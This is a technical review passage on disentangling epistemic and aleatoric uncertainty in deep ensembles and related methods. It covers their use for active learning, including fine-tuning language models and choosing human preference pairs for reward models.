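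To test orthogonality, de Jong and colleagues changed one kind of uncertainty while trying to hold the other fixed. In one experiment, they trained models on between 1% and 100% of a data set. More data should lower the epistemic estimate without changing the aleatoric one. In the other, they shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples, which should raise the aleatoric estimate and keep the epistemic one roughly constant. They used two image collections, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings, with four ways of producing varied predictions, and ran everything five times.

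Ten-member deep ensembles estimated epistemic uncertainty well. Their disagreement fell as data increased, and the estimate's correlation with the true change, which the researchers inferred from accuracy, was above 0.95. Shuffling the labels changed the disagreement only slightly. The aleatoric estimate failed the test because on CIFAR-10 it rose with the size of the data set for every type of model. Its correlation with true epistemic uncertainty averaged about 0.6 over the experiments. The pattern was the same for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, where the epistemic estimate met both requirements but the aleatoric estimate also varied with epistemic uncertainty. An alternative method splits the variance of the scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. It did worse, and its epistemic estimate rose strongly with label noise.

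Wimmer and colleagues had run similar experiments, also with ten-member ensembles, and saw the aleatoric estimate on CIFAR-10 fall as data increased. The training schedules may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues made more passes through the smaller data sets to prevent underfitting. A network trained too briefly tends to spread probability across classes, which can be mistaken for noise in the data, while one that has memorised a few examples tends to be overconfident. The estimate therefore depends on training as well as on the data.

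The two groups also disagree about how label noise should affect epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues expected it to rise somewhat, because noisy examples make the boundaries between classes harder to learn, and considered it a fault that it stayed nearly constant. De Jong and colleagues expected it to stay level and considered the same behaviour a success. A coin-toss example shows that the answer depends on how epistemic uncertainty is measured. After 20 tosses, the standard deviation of the learner's belief about the probability of heads is 0.10 for a coin that landed heads half the time and 0.04 for one that always did. But the mutual information is almost the same, at 0.032 and 0.028 bits, because each toss of the noisier coin also gives less information about that probability.

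### Tests in which the true answer is known

Shuffling labels and removing data change the average uncertainty of a whole data set. To check individual inputs, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built regression problems from the inputs of 13 real data sets. They generated new outcomes from a known distribution over functions, with known noise, so Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior for each training sample.

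One definition of epistemic uncertainty is the expected extra loss of the model in use, averaged over the functions that are still plausible. With squared error, it has two parts: the variance of the plausible functions' predictions, and the squared distance between their mean and the model's prediction. If the plausible functions' predictions of tomorrow's temperature have a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 4, a model that predicts 23 has an epistemic uncertainty of 4 + 9 = 13. If the members of an ensemble all predict about 23, the variance of their predictions would give an estimate close to zero.

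Across 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds, the 17 methods' estimates of epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations with the true values ranging from 0.16 to 0.69. For noise, the correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. The two best methods were both based on Gaussian processes. Every method's epistemic estimate was closer to the variance of the plausible functions than to the full extra loss, as expected, since these estimates leave out the model's own error.

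Knowing the truth also makes it possible to separate unavoidable correlation from entanglement. The true noise and the true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Wizgall and colleagues subtracted the true correlation from the correlation between each method's two estimates:

| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Excess, if the truth is the extra loss | Excess, if the truth is the posterior variance |
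|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| Network with a Gaussian process output | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Boosted trees that predict a distribution | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 |

The deep ensemble's estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were slightly less correlated than they should have been, using the posterior variance as the reference. This result is much milder than the one on ImageNet, but the two are hard to compare because these were small regression problems and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The methods with the least entanglement (excess correlation) were not the ones that best matched the true values. The results depend on the distributions that generated the outcomes, although the ranking of methods was fairly stable across the three types the researchers tried.

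The same study casts doubt on a popular alternative to comparing epistemic scores with the true uncertainty, which is to test whether they detect unfamiliar inputs. Models trained on white wines had to give red wines a higher epistemic score than unseen white wines. Most red wines are chemically far from the white ones, and the Gaussian process methods that led the main benchmark succeeded about 98% of the time. When Wizgall and colleagues compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, those methods dropped to about 54%, close to guessing, and the deep ensemble did best, at 67%. The best method on such a test therefore depends on how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data.

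Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, judged the estimates by how useful they were for different tasks. They trained 19 combinations of an aleatoric and an epistemic method to segment images, which means assigning a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour. The images were lung scans, head and neck scans and photographs of the retina, each outlined by four or five experts. In theory, the epistemic estimate should be better at detecting altered images, the aleatoric estimate should be better at predicting where the experts disagree, and the total should give the best-calibrated confidence.

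The theoretically correct measure outperformed the wrong one for most models and tasks. Five-member ensembles had the best overall results, both in performance and in how clearly the correct measure did better, and an ensemble of ordinary networks matched far more complicated combinations. In models with an epistemic component, the epistemic estimate was always less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, a sign of epistemic collapse. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant did not help. Christensen and colleagues caution that the wrong measure can do better for reasons other than entanglement, such as the nature of the task, so their comparison is more reliable for ranking models than for judging any one of them.

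### Correcting the two parts separately

Most methods for calibrating an ensemble adjust its total uncertainty with a single constant. This cannot help an ensemble that overestimates noise and underestimates its own ignorance. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants. Each member computes a score for every class before converting the scores into probabilities. With f_m for member m's scores and f̄ for their average, the method replaces f_m with

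[f̄ + c₂ (f_m − f̄)] / c₁.

Raising c₁ makes every member less confident, and raising c₂ moves the members further apart. The program tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on labelled validation data.

This can change the ranking of two inputs. Suppose both members of a two-member ensemble give the positive class a probability of 0.7 on the first input, so the entropy of the mean prediction is 0.88 bits. On the second input they give 0.98 and 0.5, which have a mean of 0.74 and an entropy of 0.83 bits. Setting c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2 leaves the first input unchanged, because the members agree. On the second, the members' probabilities become 0.997 and 0.125, and the entropy of the mean rises to 0.99 bits. Entropy sampling therefore switches from the first input to the second. In a two-class problem, a single constant applied to the mean prediction cannot reverse the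 order of two inputs.

Heiss and colleagues applied the method to ensembles of language models that other researchers had trained to classify text. It reduced the log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration, and ensembles of five members with the correction usually did better than ensembles of 50 with standard calibration. The corrected estimates also matched the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty more closely. With ten times as much training data, the epistemic estimate of the 50-member ensembles fell on all six data sets, while the aleatoric estimate did not fall consistently.

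The drawback for active learning is that the method needs a validation set. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that their validation sets were rather large, whereas a learner with 50 labels can set few aside for validation. The method also uses the same two constants for the whole data set, so it cannot correct an error that affects only some inputs, such as a mistake that all ensemble members share.

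In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) train two outputs on top of a fixed language model instead of splitting the uncertainty of a single prediction. One output predicts how much annotators disagree about a text, and the other predicts the size of the model's own errors. They share no trainable parameters. On five text data sets, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Part of the reduction came from penalizing correlation during training. Without the penalty, the correlation on one data set was between 0.12 and 0.23.

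Low correlation between the two outputs is easy to produce, so it matters more whether they measure the right things. On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric output tracked annotator disagreement clearly better than a deep ensemble did (a correlation of 0.74 against 0.41), though it had been trained on exactly that target. The epistemic output tracked the model's errors only slightly better than the ensemble did (0.35 against 0.28). Its training target is also questionable, because noise causes errors too. A model that correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will still be wrong about half the tosses, so an epistemic output trained to predict errors would be high for that coin.

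Mukherjee and colleagues motivate their design with a theorem by Tomov and colleagues, which shows that no function of a single predicted distribution can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The theorem does not rule out using disagreement within an ensemble, because the members give several predicted distributions, but it does apply when they have all converged to the same one. The design's separate outputs avoid that limit, but they need several annotations per text, or some other record of ambiguity, and active learning is largely meant to reduce annotation.

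### What entanglement costs when only the order matters

Ranking a pool of examples for labeling depends on the order of their epistemic scores, mainly at the top. If the epistemic and aleatoric estimates were so entangled that they ranked every input in the same order, their sum would give that order too, and BALD and entropy sampling would choose the same examples. Separating the two estimates would then make the selection neither better nor worse than entropy sampling.

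Two uncertainty estimates can be highly correlated over a pool of inputs and still disagree about which to label first. In a pool of 1,000, for example, both might rank the same 900 easy inputs last, in the same order, but rank the other 100 in exactly opposite orders. Their rank correlation over the whole pool would still be 0.998, although the ten inputs ranked first by one estimate would be the last ten of those 100 under the other. Standard image collections contain many easy images, so the correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found are compatible with very different choices of what to label. They argue that such correlations hinder active learning, but their tests covered other tasks, such as detecting corrupted images and withholding doubtful predictions.

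The direction of the error matters more than the correlation. If some noise leaks into the epistemic score, the learner ranks inputs by the epistemic part plus a fraction of the aleatoric part. A fraction of 0 gives BALD and 1 gives entropy sampling. Between the earlier coin with 100 heads and 100 tails and the one that has landed heads once, BALD prefers the second, and the order reverses only if more than 70% of the noise leaks in. Inputs with closer scores would swap with less leakage, but a learner with moderate leakage is still better protected against noise than one using entropy sampling.

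Mistaking epistemic uncertainty for noise can do more damage. If the mistake lowers every input's epistemic score by the same proportion, the ranking of inputs does not change. But if one input has 0.4 bits of true epistemic uncertainty and loses half of it, while another has 0.3 bits and loses a tenth, the scores are 0.20 and 0.27, and the learner wrongly picks the second. The experiments of de Jong and colleagues are fairly reassuring, since disagreement in deep ensembles fell reliably as data increased. They compared averages over whole data sets, however, which cannot show whether the proportion lost is the same for every input.

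Other decisions depend on the amounts of uncertainty as well as their order. De Jong and colleagues give the example of two photographs that a classifier cannot identify. One clearly shows an unfamiliar object, so a person could label it. In the other, something blocks the object from view, and the only remedy is to take a new picture. Choosing between these remedies requires knowing which kind of uncertainty is larger for the same image, so the aleatoric estimate must be sound too.

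## Applying the idea to large pretrained models

Training and retraining an ensemble of small classifiers is affordable. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so five copies need about 70 gigabytes before training begins, and an active learner would have to update all of them after every batch of labels. Pretraining the model five times, so that the members start out different, would usually cost far more than it could save on labelling. It is cheaper to pretrain once and fine-tune several copies, continuing their training on a small set of labelled examples for one task.

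### Copies of one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether copies of a pretrained language model disagree in a useful way. The data were pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, each labeled with the summary a person preferred. They gave each copy of a 417-million-parameter model a new, random final layer. To make the copies differ further, they counted each comparison either twice or not at all when training each copy. The learner then chose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of 92,858, each time taking the highest-scoring of 16 random candidates. Over five runs, neither the variance of the copies' probabilities nor the least-confidence score did significantly better than random choice.

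The uncertainty estimates could have been at fault, or the comparisons in the pool could all have been about equally informative. To check the estimates, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a model trained on the full data set, so they knew the true odds for every comparison. The rank correlation between the members' variance and their actual error was at most 0.36. They suspect that the members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the members from disagreeing. Large networks are prone to epistemic collapse even without this constraint. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models instead, but later researchers mostly tried to create variety through small additions to a single large one.

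### Heads, adapters and random indices

The simplest addition to a pretrained network is a set of small output networks, called heads. The pretrained network processes each input once to produce a list of numerical features, and each head turns those features into its own prediction. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, kept the large network fixed and computed the features in advance, which let them use models with up to 140 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. The drawback is that the heads can disagree only about how to use the features. If the pretrained network gives two different inputs nearly the same features, each head will make nearly the same prediction for both.

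Low-rank adapters change the inside of the network as well. A layer with a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter leaves these fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the original count. Five adapters therefore take little memory, although each ensemble member's prediction still requires running the whole network. One of the thin tables usually starts at zero, so every member begins as an exact copy of the pretrained model. The members may then end up as similar to one another as fully fine-tuned copies are.

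An epistemic neural network takes a random number or list of numbers, the index z, as a second input. Running it on the same example with different values of z gives different predictions, which play the part of the members' predictions. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which z is the number of the member to consult. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, used a version that adds a small network, the epinet, to a language model:

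output(x, z) = base network(x) + epinet(features of x, z).

One part of the epinet has fixed random weights, so its output varies with z for every input. The other part is trained on the labelled examples. Variation with z raises the training loss, so the trained part learns to cancel it near those examples. Suppose the fixed part adds 2z to the score for the positive class at two inputs, and only the first resembles the training data. The trained part learns to add −2z at the first input, so the predictions there no longer depend on z. It adds roughly 0 at the second. If the base network's score is 0 at the second input, the probability of the positive class is 0.88 for z = 1 and 0.12 for z = −1. These two predictions give a mutual information of 0.47 bits.

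The epinet solves one problem with fine-tuned copies, because its initial variety doesn't depend on how far training moves the copies apart. It still has the same limitation as heads, since it also works from the features of a single network. Scoring is fast because only the epinet has to run again for each new value of z.

### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

Osband and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the eight classification tasks of the GLUE benchmark. This language model has just over 100 million parameters, which was small for its time. At each training step, the learner scored 40 random examples and trained on the top four. They compared BALD and the variance of the class probabilities with entropy, the margin and random choice.

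With either measure of disagreement, BALD or variance, the epinet matched the accuracy of ordinary training on all the labels while using about half as many, averaged over the tasks. Entropy and margin improved quickly at first, but on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they levelled off before reaching the accuracy of ordinary training. Osband and colleagues attribute this to the noisy examples that get high scores on these measures. An epinet with random selection did much worse than one that used its own disagreement, so the gain did not come from the extra network alone.

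The saving in labels is hard to interpret because the 40 candidates could include examples that were already labeled, which the learner could train on again without using new labels. The score therefore determined which examples to repeat as well as which to label, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Ensembles and dropout also saved many labels in this experiment, in contrast to the results of Gleave and Irving. The difference may be due to the tasks, since most GLUE questions have a correct answer, while people often disagree about which summary is better.

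Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to robots in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They fine-tuned a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The labels were demonstrations of simulated household tasks, five per round for 15 rounds. They tried two ensemble scores and a substitute that needs only one model. The substitute is the variance that a Gaussian process would assign to a new situation, given the features of the situations already demonstrated. It is close to 1 for situations far from every demonstration and close to 0 for those already demonstrated, whatever the robot did in them.

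| Choice of demonstrations | Success after 15 rounds | New demonstrations out of 75 requests | Extra computation per round (GPU-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.7% | 46 | – |
| Two-model ensemble, disagreement in movement | 61.9% | 69 | 44 |
| Two-model ensemble, spread of the averaged prediction | 64.4% | 63 | 45 |
| Single model, Gaussian process variance | 65.7% | 75 | 1 |

These are averages over three runs. Random choice often selected demonstrations that the model already had, so it did worse partly because it collected fewer new ones. Seven of the ten tasks started with no demonstrations. The number of demonstrations per task predicted success at least as well as any of the uncertainty scores, which suggests that the scores mainly identified tasks with few demonstrations. The selection test did not include an entropy score.

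### Preferences between two answers

Developers often fine-tune chatbots on human preferences. A person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give each response a score that explains these choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring response 1 is

p = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Only their difference matters. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

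Preference learning looks like an ideal case for ranking by ensemble disagreement. Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 60% to 75% between annotators, so a prediction of 0.5 may accurately describe a pair on which people are evenly divided. Entropy sampling would send such pairs for labelling first. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that disagreement about the predicted preference is the most common uncertainty-based score in this field. Ranking by disagreement also helps annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that choosing by information gain tends to produce questions that people find easier to answer, because the gain is higher when a person's own answer is less uncertain.

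However, the members must disagree about the preference, not just the individual scores. Suppose one member scores two responses 5 and 3, and another scores them 1 and −1. They disagree widely about each response, but both predict a 0.88 probability that the first is preferred, so no label for this pair can show which member is right.

With real human labels, ranking by disagreement has done poorly without a further correction. Melo and colleagues used the same Reddit comparisons as Gleave and Irving, with an ensemble of heads on a seven-billion-parameter model, and BALD was again no better than random choice. The pool contained only about 14,000 different prompts, many of them in several comparisons. BALD's batches contained the kind of repeats that batch methods are designed to avoid, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

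Melo and colleagues added a second term to the score to reward prompts whose features lie far from those already chosen. The combined score needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on the Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which the learner had not trained on. It also did better than the random batch selection that Kirsch and colleagues proposed. With models ten and twenty times as large, the reduction in labels on Reddit posts was about the same, and BALD alone still gave no benefit. Further tests indicated that both terms contributed, so disagreement was useful when combined with a term that kept the chosen prompts varied.

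Researchers have reported much larger savings in experiments with simulated annotators. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with nine billion parameters, using a larger reward model in place of people. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 responses, and an epistemic network with 100 heads selected the pair whose predicted preference varied most between heads. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched conventional training on 200,000. The researchers attribute a large share of this gain to the choice of pairs, but the tenfold saving also includes the effect of other changes, above all updating both models after every 64 labels instead of collecting all the data first. Their projection of a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels extrapolates the fitted curves far beyond the data.

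### When the most informative pair is the wrong one

A reward model is usually needed for something narrower than predicting every preference. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used theirs to pick the best of 100 responses to each prompt. Choosing the pair of responses on which the ensemble disagreed most worked very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. This method draws two ensemble members at random and has the annotator compare their top-scoring responses. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

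Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that maximizing disagreement wastes labels on responses that the reward model already predicts are poor. Measuring more precisely how poor they are provides information about the reward model but doesn't help to find the best response. Choosing the Portuguese email in the earlier example had the same problem. Double Thompson sampling avoids it by comparing only responses that at least one ensemble member scores highest.

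Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that the best way to choose pairs changes again when the labelled pairs train the chatbot directly. They collected responses from 30 language models, used another language model as the judge, and compared several ways of selecting one pair of responses per prompt. They trained a reward model and a chatbot on each resulting data set. They fine-tuned the chatbot by direct preference optimization, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks that run from 0 to 1.

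| Choice of pair | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than random choice for the reward model and clearly worse for the chatbot. The method that did best in both columns selects pairs in which one response might be far better than the other. The researchers explain that a clear contrast gives a less noisy training signal than two similar responses. In this setting, the learner chooses the responses the chatbot trains on as well as which labels to collect, so a pair can be useful for training even if its label is easy to predict.

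The uncertainty score in this comparison was also rough. It uses the spread of the heads' scores for each response separately to estimate how far the preference could move if one score were too low and the other too high. The two members above both predict a preference of 0.88, but allowing for one standard deviation gives a range from 0.12 to almost 1. The pair of responses would therefore rank high even though the members agree. The variance of the predicted preferences, which Asghari and colleagues used, is 0 for the same pair.

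Scores based on a model's own output probabilities have not done better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that selects the prompts on which the chatbot's responses have the highest entropy, and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. On models with up to seven billion parameters, the method had no consistent advantage over random choice and took about 20 times as long per round. It did protect the least stable model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. The study is evidence against selecting by entropy, but it did not test whether selecting by disagreement works better. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which concerns models that judge each step of a solution, provides some evidence for using both, since it found that the uncertainty of a single prediction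 and the disagreement between heads complemented each other.

### Wordings, meanings and ambiguous questions

The experiment by Oh and colleagues measured entropy over whole responses, which can vary in wording even when the model has no doubt about the content. A model may be certain that the capital of France is Paris but equally likely to phrase the answer in four ways. The entropy is then 2 bits if each wording counts as a separate outcome, but 0 if answers with the same meaning count as one. Disagreement between ensemble members has the same problem. If one member always answers "Paris" and another always answers "It is Paris", the mutual information is 1 bit, yet a label would teach neither anything about France. One remedy is to group answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. Asking which of two responses is better also helps, since equivalent wordings should get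 similar scores. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

Ambiguous questions cause a different difficulty. "Who is the president of this country?" has no single answer until someone names the country, and no amount of training will change that. By the usual definition this is aleatoric uncertainty, but it disappears if the person who asked adds a few words. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, measure it by varying the question instead of the model:

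1. Generate several clarifications of the question, such as "This country refers to the US."
2. Add each clarification to the question and record the model's probabilities for the possible answers.
3. Average these probabilities and compute the entropy of the result, which is the total uncertainty.
4. Split the total into the average entropy of the separate predictions and the mutual information between the answer and the clarification.

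The formula is the same one used for ensembles, but its two terms swap meanings. There is only one model, and disagreement between its answers to the clarified versions of a question indicates ambiguity instead of missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues treat the average entropy, which remains after the question is clarified, as an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose there are two clarifications, the United States and France. The model is certain who the American president is but splits its probability equally between two names for the French president. The averaged prediction gives the three names probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average entropy of the separate predictions is 0.5 bits, so the remaining 1 bit comes from the ambiguity. Labelling the original question would be a poor use of money, because annotators might have different countries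 in mind. Labelling the question about France would address the half bit that the model could learn. Hou and colleagues likewise recommend rewriting the question when the ambiguity is high, and giving the model more knowledge when the average entropy of the separate predictions is high.

They chose this approach partly because a simpler one had failed. When they gave ChatGPT different sets of worked examples and treated the results as an ensemble, the aleatoric estimate was hardly higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones.

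The second term is a less reliable guide to what to label than the first. It measures missing knowledge only if ambiguity is the sole source of noise, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. For a perfectly clear question about the next toss of a fair coin, the term would be a full bit. The estimate also depends on the list of clarifications. If the list omits a reading to which the model still gives some probability, the resulting spread in its answers will be counted as ignorance. Ranking clarified questions by this term would be entropy sampling on a better set of questions. A learner would still need some measure of disagreement to distinguish randomness, as in the coin toss, from missing knowledge, as in the question about the French president.
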